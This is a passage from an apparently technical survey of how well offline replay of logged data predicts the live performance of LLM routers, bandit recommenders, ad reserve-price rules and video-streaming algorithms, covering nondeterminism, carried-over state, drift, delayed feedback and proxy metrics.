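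Gonuguntla acknowledges that the study has important limits. It used two small models from one family, with one agent program and one benchmark. The original runs solved only 0% to 3% of tasks, which left just five decisive predictions. The results show clearly that recorded runs stop matching what actually happens after a switch, but not that replay would rank competing routers in the wrong order. More capable models might often reach the same correct fix through different steps, in which case replay could predict outcomes better than actions.

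Gonuguntla considers replay sound for single-turn routing, where the router picks one model per prompt and the prompt doesn't depend on that choice. The results therefore don't undermine the use of tables such as RouterBench for separate prompts.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same answer

Many of the controls in that experiment diverged from the original run, even though they used the same model, the same conversation and temperature 0. The small model's controls diverged at 90% to 96% of forks, and the large model's at about half. The two models differed in both size and compression format (FP8 and AWQ), so we can't tell which difference caused the gap.

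Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains a common cause. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the total. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change that order. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on how busy the server is. This usually has no visible effect, but it can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

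When the lab asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, it got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". In an agent, a small difference like this can change a command, which changes the result the model reads next, so the runs may diverge further.

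Adding the numbers in the same order for every batch size made all 1,000 answers identical, but it raised the time for a test workload from 26 seconds to 42 seconds, or to 55 seconds without an improved component. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34% for its own version. Setting a random seed isn't enough by itself, because a seed controls the random choice of tokens but not these numerical differences, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

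An evaluator who compares a switched run only with the original recording will therefore attribute some ordinary variation to the switch. For the small model, ordinary variation accounted for most of the measured change. After an early switch, 94% of later actions changed, but 67% also changed in the controls, which had no switch.

### When a conversation or a cache carries over

A router that chooses a model only once per task can still affect later tasks if the tasks share a history. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which agents did series of related tasks, such as buying several products that had to be compatible. The model changed between tasks, and the new model received the previous model's full history.

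Models generally did better after inheriting a stronger model's history than with their own, and worse after inheriting a weaker model's. For example, Qwen3.5-4B scored about 35 percentage points higher on shopping tasks after inheriting the history of the much larger Qwen3.5-27B. The differences were smaller but remained when Choi and colleagues compared only runs whose earlier tasks had the same successes and failures. The new model also copied some of the old one's behavior, such as writing more detailed search queries, which may explain part of the effect.

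A strong model's score depends on which model handled the earlier tasks, so a table with one score per model and task can't represent this effect. The score also depends on how the history is passed on. Summarising the small Qwen model's history raised the large model's average from 23.7% to 29.9%, but summarising the large model's history lowered the small model's average from 28.6% to 14.7%.

Switching models can also change the price of the next call. Model providers often charge much less for text that a model has recently processed, because they keep the intermediate results in a cache. *TwinRouterBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 13-step coding task where the ninth step used the most expensive class of model. That step cost $0.0103 if the same model had handled all the earlier steps, but $0.0368 if cheaper models had, because the expensive model then had to process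 the whole conversation for the first time. Using cheaper models for some steps still reduced the total cost by about 40%. Unlike changes in an agent's behaviour, this effect is easy to include in replay, since the evaluator can calculate it from the order of the calls and the price list.

### Users, queues and bidders

A person who has just watched three cooking videos may enjoy a fourth less. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) models this by setting the expected reward of option k at time t to

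μₖ,ₜ = bₖ − λₖ · sₖ,ₜ

where bₖ is the option's base reward, sₖ,ₜ is the user's current level of satiation with it, and λₖ is how much satiation matters. Satiation rises each time the policy picks the option and fades when it picks something else. Option A in the earlier example has a base reward of 0.6 and a λ of 0.4, with satiation that jumps to 1 after each use and disappears after one round's rest. In the paper's model, it builds up and fades more gradually.

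*Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) studies a simpler case, where an option's expected reward depends only on how many times the policy has picked it, and never rises as that number grows. Replay can handle this if the evaluator records each option's rewards in order and reveals the nth reward when the policy picks that option for the nth time. Satiation is harder to replay because the time since the option was last picked also matters. KuaiRec, the nearly complete table of reactions to videos, stores one reaction per person and video, so an evaluator can't use it to tell how that reaction would have changed after a different sequence of videos.

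Users can also improve with practice. A new page layout might slow people down on the first day but save them time after a week, so a table of first-time outcomes would make the layout look worse than it is.

When jobs share a server, a choice can also delay later jobs. Suppose a fast server takes one second per job, a slow one takes two, and a new job arrives every 0.8 seconds. Replaying a table of how long each job takes on its own gives an average of 1 second for always using the fast server and 1.33 seconds for sending every third job to the slow one. But the fast server can't keep up in live use if it gets every job. Each job waits 0.2 seconds longer than the one before, so the 101st waits 20 seconds before it starts. Sending every third job to the slow server prevents a growing queue and keeps the average at 1.4 seconds, including waits. An evaluator can recalculate the queue during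 replay if they know when jobs arrive and how long each takes on each server. The recorded total times aren't enough, because they include waits caused by the old policy.

In advertising auctions, advertisers respond deliberately to the reserve price, the lowest price at which a website will sell an advertising slot. In *Support-aware offline policy selection for advertising marketplaces*, Shekhar and Howard (2026) replayed 53 million recorded auctions under 19 reserve-price rules. Their method assumes that every advertiser would have made the same bids under each rule. In the replay, a sale still happens if a recorded bid is at least as high as the new reserve, and the slot sells for the original price or the new reserve, whichever is higher.

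The best rule raised revenue by 47.66% in replay, but Shekhar and Howard stress that this isn't an estimate of its live effect. Suppose an advertiser with a daily budget of $100 bids $2 for each slot and buys 100 slots at $1 each. If the reserve price rises to $1.80, replay predicts revenue of $180. But the advertiser can afford only 55 slots at that price, so its spending stays at about $100.

A rule's live value can be written as V = R + Γ, where R is its value in replay and Γ is the effect of bidders' reactions. More auctions can make the estimate of R more precise but provide no information about Γ. On a later set of auctions, the best rule again did well, gaining 43.87% compared with 29.97% for the second-best rule, but the bidders in that set weren't responding to the new rules either. If reactions reduced the best rule's gain by 14 percentage points more than the second-best rule's,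 the second-best rule would be better.

An ordinary A/B test doesn't fully solve this problem, because advertisers who save money in one group of auctions can spend it in the other. Researchers therefore sometimes switch the whole market between rules over time, or assign different rules to separate clusters of the market.

### Replaying network speeds in video streaming

Engineers test video players with a method called trace-driven simulation, which has the same weakness. A player downloads a video in short chunks, and an algorithm chooses the picture quality of each chunk. To test a new algorithm, a simulator replays the download speeds recorded in earlier sessions. If the player has b seconds of video stored, and the next chunk is s megabits, lasts T seconds and downloads at a speed of c, the simulator updates the store to

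b′ = max(0, b − s/c) + T

The simulator lets s depend on the new algorithm but keeps c as recorded. Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022) point out in *CausalSim* that the algorithm's choices also affect c. A connection needs time to reach full speed, so a small download may have a lower average speed than a large one. Suppose an old algorithm downloaded 2-megabit chunks at 4 megabits per second, and a new one picks 8-megabit chunks that each last two seconds. The simulator predicts that each chunk takes two seconds to download, so the store never grows. If the larger download actually averages 8 megabits per second, it takes only one second, and the store grows by a second per chunk.

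They measured the resulting errors with data from Puffer, a streaming service that assigns algorithms to sessions at random. The data covered more than 230,000 sessions and five algorithms. They hid one algorithm's sessions, predicted its stall rate (the share of time viewers spend waiting for video) from the other algorithms' sessions, and compared the prediction with the actual rate. Plain trace replay was off by 49% to 68%. A neural network trained to predict the player's behaviour, which also took the recorded speeds as given, was off by 29% to 187%. Their own method, which estimates how speeds would have changed, was off by 2% to 28%.

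They then used their method to improve BOLA1, an algorithm that had stalled 82% more than a rival called BBA. They chose a new version that their method predicted would stall less than BBA. Plain replay predicted that it would stall 34% more. When they deployed it on Puffer, it stalled about 30% less than BBA. If they had trusted plain replay, they would have rejected a version that worked well. This was only one deployment, but BBA ran alongside the new version, so changes in Puffer's audience can't easily explain the result.

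### Recording whole runs

The simplest remedy for agents is to treat a whole run as one choice. The evaluator runs every model on every task from start to finish and records the final results in the table, with one row per task. Ordinary replay is then valid as long as tasks don't affect each other. If tasks share a history, as in the experiments by Choi and colleagues, each row must cover the whole series of tasks.

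However, such a table can't evaluate a router that switches models partway through a task. The evaluator can add a few fixed plans as extra options, such as "start with the small model and switch after three steps", but Yang and colleagues note that testing every combination of n models over m steps takes nᵐ runs. With eleven models and nine steps, that is about 2.4 billion runs for one task.

### Branching live runs

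Branching, the method used in *The Replay Gap*, gives real outcomes, but it tests only selected switches, and each fork needs a new run. Gonuguntla needed four extra runs for every original one to test one switch at two points, each with a control. According to *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), such a comparison is valid only if the evaluator can restore the full state, reset the environment properly, and specify how the agent will behave after the fork. This is possible with a software environment, but nobody can return a viewer or an advertising market to exactly the same state.

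Yang and colleagues used a greedy search to reduce the number of runs needed. They grouped models into four tiers by price and ability and started from a run in which a strong model solved the task. Starting at the first step, they found the cheapest tier that still led to a successful run without adding steps, fixed that choice, and moved to the next step. For nine steps, this means testing at most 27 combinations of step and cheaper tier, compared with 4⁹ = 262,144 sequences of tiers in a full search, although trying several models per tier adds more runs. The greedy search can miss better plans, such as one in which an expensive first step makes all the later ones easy.

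The resulting labels give the cheapest tier that worked at each step, and the benchmark counts a run as failed if a router picks a lower tier at any step. By this standard, one rule-based router failed 39 of 40 coding tasks. In live runs on 100 other tasks, the same router solved 73, and Claude Opus 4.6 alone solved 74. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but the offline tasks should have been easier, since a strong model had already solved all of them. The router probably did better live because an agent can often notice a mistake made at a weak step and correct it later.

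The labels were more useful for training. A router trained on them solved 75 of the 100 live tasks for $25.66, less than half of Opus's $54.73. With only 100 tasks, the difference between 74 and 75 means little.

Evaluators can also choose fork points more carefully. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) uses a language model to find the point in a conversation where a different user reply would most likely change the agent's behaviour, then branches there. This finds varied behaviour with fewer runs. But the average effect at these points would overstate the effect at a typical one, because the method picks points where the effect is likely to be large.

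A small live pilot can at least catch serious mistakes. Zhang describes a study of a critic, a model that predicts when an agent will fail and interrupts it. The critic predicted failures very well on recorded runs, but using it live lowered one model's success rate by 26 percentage points and barely affected another's. The study's suggested pilot has 50 tasks. If about half the tasks succeed and the runs with and without the critic are independent, the difference in success rate has a standard error of about 10 points, so the pilot would probably reveal a 26-point drop but could easily miss a 5-point one.

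### Modelling the response

When branching is impossible, an evaluator can try to predict how rewards would have changed. For each download, Alomar and colleagues' model estimates the network's hidden condition, which the algorithm doesn't affect, then predicts the speed a different choice would have achieved under the same condition.

The hidden conditions can't be checked directly, so the method relies on random assignment. If Puffer assigns algorithms at random, each should run under the same mix of network conditions. The researchers therefore train a second neural network to predict from the estimated conditions which algorithm was running, and adjust the first network until the second predicts no better than chance. Logs collected without random assignment wouldn't support this step, because an algorithm might have been used mainly on fast connections.

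The same approach worked, less accurately, in a simulation of eight servers with unknown speeds. Its median error in predicting how long jobs would take, including waiting, was 27%, compared with 468% for an ordinary neural network. The method assumes that the algorithm doesn't affect the hidden conditions. It also can't reliably tell apart policies that perform almost equally. On Puffer, for example, it ranked BOLA1 and a similar algorithm in the wrong order.

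Modelling people is riskier than modelling a network. If viewers in the log rarely saw the same type of video twice in a row, a satiation model fitted to their data may be badly wrong about a policy that often repeats a type. Advertisers may also adopt strategies they have never tried, which would not appear in any log.

### Why importance weights break down

Importance weighting can in principle handle choices that affect later steps, but the weights for whole runs soon become enormous, as with the eleven-model log earlier. Even if a service picks at random between just two models at each step, a logged run of 50 steps has about a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of matching a particular router's choices.

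Logs from a single model also make it hard to estimate what another model would have done, because the evaluator has to weight the text of each command, and there are endless ways to write one. If the logging model gives each token of the other model's 20-token command a probability of one half, the whole command has a probability of about one in a million. At temperature 0, the logging model would in theory write only one command in each situation and give every other command a probability of zero, so the log would lack the support that weighting requires.

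A service can avoid both problems by randomising just one decision per run. For example, it could start every task with the small model and toss a coin 30% of the way through to decide whether to switch. Half of the runs then show what happens after a switch, so each has a weight of only 2, and the evaluator doesn't need the probability of any text. With 1,000 runs and a success rate near 50%, the estimated effect of switching would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The result would apply only to that switch at that point, and testing a different switch or point would require more live runs.

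## Can replay represent drift, delay and missing feedback?

Many changes in a live service don't depend on the policy. Providers cut prices and update models, new options appear, and customers' tastes shift with the seasons. Feedback may also arrive days late or never. Basic replay includes none of this, because the evaluator shuffles the rows and reveals a reward after every choice. Evaluators can add drift and delay, but they have to decide what form these take.

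### What a shuffle removes

Shuffling spreads each period's rows across the whole stream. If a model got worse in June, it appears slightly worse all year in the shuffled stream. After a price cut, the old and new prices alternate at random, and a morning's burst of similar requests is scattered across the stream. An option that launched in June seems to have been available from the start, or to come and go.

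This favours policies with long memories. Suppose a stream has ten rows and two options. A gives a reward of 0.9 in the first five rows and 0.3 in the last five, while B always gives 0.5, so the better option switches halfway. Both policies see both rewards after each choice, so neither needs to explore. The long-memory policy picks the option with the higher average reward so far, or A if the averages are equal. The short-memory policy picks whichever option did better in the previous row. Both start with A.

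| Policy | Total, shuffled (average over all orders) | Total, original order |
|---|---|---|
| Long memory | 5.75 | 6.0 |
| Short memory | 5.40 | 6.8 |

In the original order, the long-memory policy never switches from A, because the early rewards keep A's average above 0.5 to the end. The short-memory policy switches to B after one reward of 0.3. On shuffled rows, one bad reward from A does little to predict the reward in the next row, so switching mostly gives up A's higher average reward.

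Tuning on shuffled rows has the same bias. The router in *ParetoBandit* has a forgetting factor, γ, which reduces the weight of old observations with each new request. When Taberner-Miller tuned it only for performance on a stable stream, the best value was γ = 1, which means no forgetting.

### Keeping the original order

Replaying the rows in their original order keeps the trends and bursts but gives the evaluator only one history. Li and colleagues note that when the set of news articles changes, the logged events may still be independent but no longer come from the same distribution. Averaging over full shuffles would remove the changes the evaluator wants to study. As a compromise, the evaluator can shuffle rows within each week but keep the weeks in order, which preserves slow trends but not bursts within a week.

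The original order also helps only if the outcomes were recorded when the cases arrived. Suppose a team collects a year of prompts, then runs every model on all of them in December. The table shows how the prompts changed, but every answer comes from December's models. The team can apply each month's prices to the recorded token counts and hide each model until its launch date, but it can't get answers from model versions that no longer exist. A table that pools exam questions has no meaningful order, so its users have to add drift themselves.

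### A price drop and a quality drop

Taberner-Miller did this in April 2026 with a full table of quality scores and costs for three models.

| Model | Average quality | Average cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.793 | $0.000029 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.923 | $0.00053 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.932 | $0.015 |

The 1,824 test prompts formed three phases of 608. Conditions were normal in the first phase, changed abruptly in the second and returned to normal in the third. Each experiment used 20 seeds.

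The router picks the model with the highest predicted quality plus an exploration bonus, minus a cost penalty. Part of that penalty, λ, responds to spending after each request:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + 0.05 · (c̄ₜ/B − 1), kept between 0 and 5

Here c̄ₜ is a running average of recent costs and B is the budget per request. If recent spending is twice the budget, λ rises by 0.05 with each request, which pushes the router towards cheaper models. While λ is above zero, the router also excludes models above a price limit. The router's forgetting factor is 0.997, so an observation loses half its weight after about 231 requests.

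In the price experiment, Gemini's price fell to match Llama's in the second phase and returned to normal in the third. The table shows spending as a multiple of the budget for the full router and a version that forgets old data but has no budget control.

| Budget per request | Budget control | Normal price | Price drop | Price restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.00030 | Yes | 1.01 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
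| $0.00030 | No | 2.62 | 0.88 | 5.50 |
| $0.00066 | Yes | 0.99 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| $0.00066 | No | 1.50 | 0.43 | 4.13 |
| $0.0019 | Yes | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| $0.0019 | No | 3.08 | 0.17 | 4.93 |

The full router never exceeded its budget by more than 4% in any phase. It also used the price drop to raise average quality by 0.071 at the tightest budget and 0.018 at the loosest. Forgetting without budget control made overspending worse. After the price returned to normal, a router with forgetting alone spent 5.50 times the tightest budget, while one with neither feature spent 1.09 times. This is probably because the router's estimates for expensive models become less certain as old data lose weight, so it explores those models more.

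In the quality experiment, Mistral's score fell to 0.75 while its price stayed the same, so the router could detect the problem only from the rewards. At the middle budget, the router cut Mistral's share of requests from 71% to 50%. After Mistral recovered, its share rose only to 54%. Average quality in the third phase was 0.863, or 97.5% of the 0.885 in the first.

The recovery is less complete than it sounds, because sending every prompt to Llama would have scored about 0.793, which is already 90% of the first-phase level. The router recovered about three-quarters of the remaining gap. In further tests at the same budget, it returned to 97% of its original quality within 608 prompts if the failing model's score was no more than about 17% below the router's normal average. With 1,216 prompts, it could recover from a fall of about 30%.

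Taberner-Miller also added a new model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, after the first phase. The router had to use it for 20 requests and could then choose freely. When the new model was good and cheap, the router adopted it within about 142 requests in all 80 runs, although the model handled only about 4% of requests at the tightest budget and 10% at the loosest. When the model's quality was poor, the router rejected it in every run.

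### Reusing the first phase's prompts

In the price and quality experiments, the third phase repeats the first phase's prompts. By then, the router retains little of what it learned from them. Because both phases use the same prompts, a difference between their results can't come from one having harder prompts.

The longer recovery test supposedly used 1,216 fresh prompts in its third phase. But the first two phases used 608 prompts each, which left only 608 of the 1,824, so half of the third phase's prompts must have come from the first phase.

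Replay lets the evaluator avoid reusing prompts within a run. The evaluator can run the same stream twice, once with the quality drop and once without, and compare the third phases. Both third phases then have the same prompts, which can all be new to the router.

### What injected drift can establish

Injected drift can show whether a policy reacts, how fast, and which of its parts is responsible, because the evaluator knows exactly what changed and when. It can't show how often such changes happen in practice, which determines whether forgetting is worthwhile. Suppose forgetting lowers reward by 0.001 per prompt in stable periods and prevents a total loss of 20 each time a model fails. It then increases overall reward only if failures occur more than once every 20,000 prompts.

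The results also depend on the type of change. Taberner-Miller's changes were sudden, affected one model at a time and then reversed completely. The router was tuned on a similar change, in which Mistral's score fell to 0.50 halfway through the stream. Taberner-Miller also set the router's target reaction time to 500 requests to suit phases of about 600. The chosen settings also worked when either of the other models failed, and target times of 250 and 1,000 requests gave similar results. But the experiments didn't include slow drift over many thousands of requests.

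Other researchers have simulated a wider range of changes. *Extending Open Bandit Pipeline to Simulate Industry Challenges* (van den Akker, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulator from the travel company Booking.com that can produce sudden, incremental, gradual and seasonal drift. In tests with sudden and seasonal drift, four standard bandit policies all lost a lot of reward, and none recovered within about the time it had originally taken to learn.

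*RIE-Greedy* (2026) gradually moves customers from one set of preferences to another. To create the second set, it turns some recorded successes into failures and an equal number of failures into successes, so the average success rate stays the same. A policy has to detect that different cases now succeed, which it can't do by tracking the average alone.

If both versions of an updated model are available, the evaluator can record both versions' results on every prompt and switch from one to the other partway through the stream. This reproduces a real change in quality, although the evaluator chooses when it happens. Subtracting a fixed amount from a model's scores is simpler but less realistic, since a real update may improve some answers and make others worse.

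### Simulating delayed, missing and noisy feedback

Besides the fixed reward table, which includes no delays, Taberner-Miller lists the rewards themselves as a limitation. They were deterministic scores from a language model, so the study doesn't show how the router would handle sparse and noisy human ratings. A full table makes it possible to test all of these feedback problems, because the evaluator can separate the reward that counts towards the score from the feedback the policy receives:

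1. Add the chosen option's true reward to the score immediately.
2. Decide at random whether the policy will ever receive feedback for this row, and if so, after how many rounds.
3. Add any noise to the feedback and put it in a queue.
4. Before each new choice, deliver all the feedback that is due.

The evaluator should draw the delays and missing feedback in advance so that competing policies face the same ones. If delays are measured in hours, the evaluator also needs timestamps, since an hour might cover ten prompts at night and a thousand at noon.

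Replay that gives instant feedback on every row overstates how well learning policies would perform with delayed or missing feedback. It doesn't affect fixed policies, because they don't use feedback. Suppose a fixed router averages a reward of 0.70 per prompt, while a learning router averages 0.60 until it has received 1,000 rewards and 0.75 after that. Over 10,000 prompts with instant feedback, the learning router averages 0.735, which beats the fixed router. If only one prompt in five produces feedback, the learning router needs 5,000 prompts to collect 1,000 rewards, and its average falls to 0.675, below the fixed router's.

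The effect of delay can be modest in a stable environment. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) shows that for policies like UCB, delay adds a penalty to regret but doesn't multiply it. van den Akker and colleagues found something similar in simulations with average delays of about 1,000 rounds. An ε-greedy policy's reward per round was roughly the same as without delay after about 10,000 rounds, but a test of 1,824 prompts would have ended long before then.

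Delay did much more harm when the simulated environment was seasonal. If a season lasts 5,000 rounds and feedback takes 1,000 rounds to arrive, the policy spends the first fifth of each season learning only from the previous season's feedback. Replaying a shuffled table with delays would therefore understate the harm they do in a changing environment.

Del. distributions with the same average can harm a policy by different amounts. *Neural Contextual Bandits Under Delayed Feedback Constraints* (Moghimi, Jose and Moothedath, 2025) added random delays to fully labelled datasets of handwritten digits and mushrooms. It compared three delay distributions, each with an average of 30 rounds. Regret was lowest with the Pareto distribution, even though it produces some extremely long delays and breaks an assumption of the paper's theory. This is probably because half of its delays are no more than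 about two rounds, while the uniform distribution has a median of 30.

Measured delays, when available, are a better basis for a simulation. *Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (2018) takes them from an advertising dataset in which some delays were far longer than the rest. Delays can also depend on the outcome. If a purchase takes days, the policy can't yet distinguish a slow buyer from someone who will never buy. If it treats a purchase that hasn't happened yet as a failure, it will underestimate the value of the actions it has tried recently.

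**Missing feedback.** In a 2026 study, Wei and colleagues simulated routing 60,000 prompts among six models while limiting how many rewards the router could look up. Their router stored its past answers and requested rewards for the most informative ones, while a simpler version could request a reward only for the current prompt. With 1,000 rewards, their router's regret was 3,583, which was 5% lower than the simpler version's 3,790. With 20,000 rewards, it was 1,568, which was 25% lower than the simpler version's 2,091. More feedback therefore lowered both routers' regret and widened the gap between them.

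Sparse feedback can also make a forgetting rate unsuitable. At 0.997 per request, *ParetoBandit*'s router has an effective memory of about 333 requests. If users rated 5% of answers, those requests would yield only about 17 ratings across all three models, each with 26 weights to estimate. Taberner-Miller notes that the forgetting rate would need retuning for a service with such sparse feedback.

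Hiding rewards at random is also an optimistic way to simulate missing feedback, because unhappy users may be more likely to respond. Suppose 20% of dissatisfied users rate an answer but only 5% of satisfied users do. A model that satisfies 80% of users will get 50% good ratings, and one that satisfies 60% will get 27%. The better model still ranks first here, but it might not if its mistakes annoyed people more than the other model's and so attracted more ratings.

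**Noise.** Adding noise only to the feedback makes learning harder without changing what the score means. For example, reversing 10% of yes-or-no ratings at random shrinks the apparent gap between those two models from 20 percentage points to 16. The amount of noise should be realistic. Moghimi and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of about 0.03, which hardly matters when rewards are mainly yes or no.

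### When the policy learns from a proxy

Sometimes the outcome a business cares about arrives too late to learn from. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, studied this problem at Thumbtack, an online marketplace that sends push notifications. The goal is a conversion, such as a booking, which may take weeks, so the policy learns from a faster proxy, such as same-day activity. If a full table contains both, the evaluator can reveal the proxy to the policy and score its choices by conversions.

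The August 2026 study first tested proxies in simulations, where the right answer was known. In one, five options had conversion rates from 10% to 30%. The proxy was the user's actual outcome plus some noise and a bonus that was larger for worse options. The proxy and the outcome had a correlation of +0.77 across users, but the proxy ranked the options in exactly the reverse of their true order. A policy that maximised the proxy chose the worst option and got 50% fewer conversions than random choice, and 67% fewer than the best option.

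Both correlations can hold because one compares users and the other compares the options' averages. Suppose the worst option converts 10% of users and gets a bonus of 0.5, while the best converts 30% and gets none. Without noise, every user who converts has a proxy of at least 1 and every user who doesn't has at most 0.5, so the proxy perfectly separates users who convert from those who don't. But its average is 0.6 for the worst option and 0.3 for the best. Lee and colleagues also tested a harmless proxy whose bonus favoured the better options. Its correlation across users was almost the same, at +0.80, so that correlation alone could not have been used to tell which proxy was dangerous.

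A test on public data about forest types produced the same problem. The seven options were the possible types, and the goal was to pick the right one. The proxy was the confidence of a classifier trained to give extra weight to rare types, a common adjustment for unbalanced data. With a strong adjustment, maximising the proxy gave 27% lower accuracy than always choosing the best fixed option, although the correlation across individual cases was still +0.32.

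Another simulation compared two proxies that favoured the same options, one available for every event and the other for only 10%. A static estimate, which scored each policy after it had learned from the whole training log, showed no difference. In step-by-step replay, the policy with the frequent proxy led by 50 percentage points early on. The static estimate did not show this gap because even the sparse proxy provided about 8,400 observations in the full training log, enough to find the best options, while a policy that learns during the stream makes its early choices with far fewer.

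The difference also appeared in simulated data from the Open Bandit Pipeline, a public toolkit. After about 18,000 rounds, the policy with the frequent proxy had a value of 0.737 and the one with the sparse proxy 0.690, compared with 0.641 for random choice and 0.768 for the best possible policy. On the forest data, the policy with the frequent proxy led throughout.

Lee and colleagues also simulated delays of 0, 7 and 14 days. The policy learned nothing until the first feedback arrived, and with a 14-day delay it had not settled on a good policy after 60 days. Extra traffic can speed up learning once feedback arrives, but it can't shorten the wait for feedback or final conversions.

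### What happened on the marketplace

The evidence from Thumbtack's own service is much weaker, and Lee and colleagues call it directional. It comes from one randomised test of about five messages. The same-day proxy ranked the messages almost in reverse order of their 30-day conversion rates, with a correlation of about −0.8. With five messages, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation that low about 7% of the time. In replay, learning again seemed faster with a more frequent proxy, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Because the log was partial, rejection replay could use only about a fifth of the events.

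Thumbtack then ran a new test with the proxy that the analysis supported. With a one-day proxy, the policy would again have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or near the bottom after 25 days. Adding users' session activity to the proxy roughly tripled the share of users who gave any positive signal, without changing which messages the policy preferred.

Overall, however, the new test showed no improvement in business results. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the messages performing almost identically in the group that produced most of the conversions. In one other group, the policy did 43% better than random assignment, but they call this finding exploratory. They did not randomly assign users to policies trained on different proxies, so the test can't show whether the new proxy led to more conversions than the old one would have.

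## How well have replayed results matched live ones?

Few studies have compared offline scores with live results for the same policies. The closest agreement came from Yahoo!, which logged randomly chosen articles during the same days as the live test. In several other cases, the policy that did best offline did not do best live, probably because the offline test rewarded something different or used data that did not resemble live conditions.

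### Yahoo!'s front page

From 1 to 10 November 2009, Yahoo! showed one group of visitors random articles from a pool of about 20, which produced a partial log of about 40 million events. Another group saw whichever article an existing algorithm rated highest at the time. Li and colleagues recorded that top article every five minutes and treated the resulting schedule as a fixed policy. They estimated its click rate from the random log by rejection replay and presented the results in 2011.

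The offline and live click rates were very close, both for individual articles with more than 20,000 live views and for the whole policy on each day. As theory predicts, the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of matched events.

The results agreed only after Li and colleagues corrected for repeated views. The top article often stayed on top, so live visitors could see it several times in a row and were probably less likely to click on each view. Visitors in the random group usually saw a different article each time. Li and colleagues therefore counted one person's consecutive views of the same article as a single view. For example, if 1,000 people each see an article three times in a row and 60 of them click once, the click rate is 2% per view but 6% per distinct view. The 6% rate is fairer to compare with random traffic, where most people see the article once.

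They also tested three learning policies. One picked the article with the highest click rate overall, one kept separate click rates for 18 groups of visitors by age and gender, and one predicted clicks from each visitor's features. Here the levels did not agree, because the live site followed business rules that were missing from the log, such as forcing an article to appear at a certain time. Li and colleagues found that these rules changed every policy's live click rate by roughly the same factor on a given day, though the factor varied between days. For each policy and day, they calculated

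ρ = offline click rate / live click rate

If replay preserves comparisons, two policies should have the same ρ on the same day, even if that value isn't 1. Plotting one policy's ρ against the other's should therefore give a line with a slope of about 1. The slope was 1.019 for the overall and grouped policies over 16 days in 2009, and 1.113 for the overall and feature-based policies over 18 days in 2010. Individual days were typically off the first line by about 0.06 and off the second by about 0.08.

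Li and colleagues conclude that replay preserved the policies' relative performance, but a slope of 1.113 leaves some doubt about small differences. If that line passes through the origin, replay inflated one policy's click rate by about 11% relative to the other's. Suppose policy A gets a click rate of 5.0% in replay and 4.0% live, so its ρ is 1.25, and policy B gets 5.5% in replay. If B had the same ρ, it would get 4.4% live. If B's ρ were 11.3% higher than A's, B would get 3.95% live, slightly less than A.

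The live policies also learned from clicks in the random group, so their own choices had less influence on what they learned than in an ordinary bandit. That makes this an easier test of replay.

### When the offline winner lost

Garcin, Faltings and colleagues (2014) report in *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch* that recommending the most popular stories on the Swiss news site was the best strategy offline and the worst one live. Recommenders that tracked each reader's behaviour in real time raised the live click rate by up to 35%.

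The offline test measured accuracy, or how well a recommender predicted what people would read. Recommending popular stories scores well on such a test because many people read them anyway, but it adds little if the reader has already seen the story on the front page. A larger log of the same kind wouldn't have solved this problem. *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics*, by Maksai, Garcin and Faltings, combined accuracy with other measures, such as the variety of the recommendations, to predict live performance.

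The German public broadcaster ARD had a similar surprise in 2025, which Hauck, Huber and colleagues (2025) describe in *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint*. They compared three recommenders on 90 days of viewing data, then ran a two-week A/B test with 109,318 users. The offline score below is higher when the videos people watched are nearer the top of the list. The playback rate is the average share of a video that people watched.

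| Recommender | Offline score | Live click rate | Live playback rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.099 | 3.60% | 44.7% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.095 | 3.60% | 45.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.094 | 3.87% | 49.7% |

The nearest-neighbour method, the simplest of the three, ranked last offline but first in the live test. The differences in click rate were not statistically significant, so the evidence that the ranking reversed comes from the playback rate, which the offline score didn't measure. The live service also removed videos that the user had already watched and recommended only the first episode of a series. These filters may have reduced the neural network's advantage.

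Video streaming allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can run the same algorithms on recorded network conditions and in a randomised trial. In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) describe such a trial on Puffer, with 458,801 streams and five algorithms for choosing picture quality. They also built an emulator in which real video players downloaded a ten-minute clip over links that followed recorded broadband speeds.

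In the emulator, a learned algorithm called Pensieve stalled least and a planning algorithm called MPC had the best picture quality. In the live trial, neither clearly beat BBA, a simple older rule based on how much video the player has stored. BBA stalled less than MPC at similar picture quality, and had better picture quality than Pensieve at a similar stall rate.

A fourth algorithm, Fugu, predicts how long each download will take. When Yan and colleagues trained it on Puffer's own data, it was the only algorithm that consistently beat BBA on both stalls and picture quality. Its live performance was "horrible" when they trained it in the emulator instead. Versions trained on Puffer data from February to May still did about as well in August as one retrained every day, so the emulator-trained version probably failed because the emulator's conditions were unrealistic, rather than because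 of drift over time.

The live results were noisy too. Only 3% of streams stalled, and even with 1.75 years of video per algorithm, the 95% confidence interval for a stall rate was ±10% to ±17% of the rate itself.

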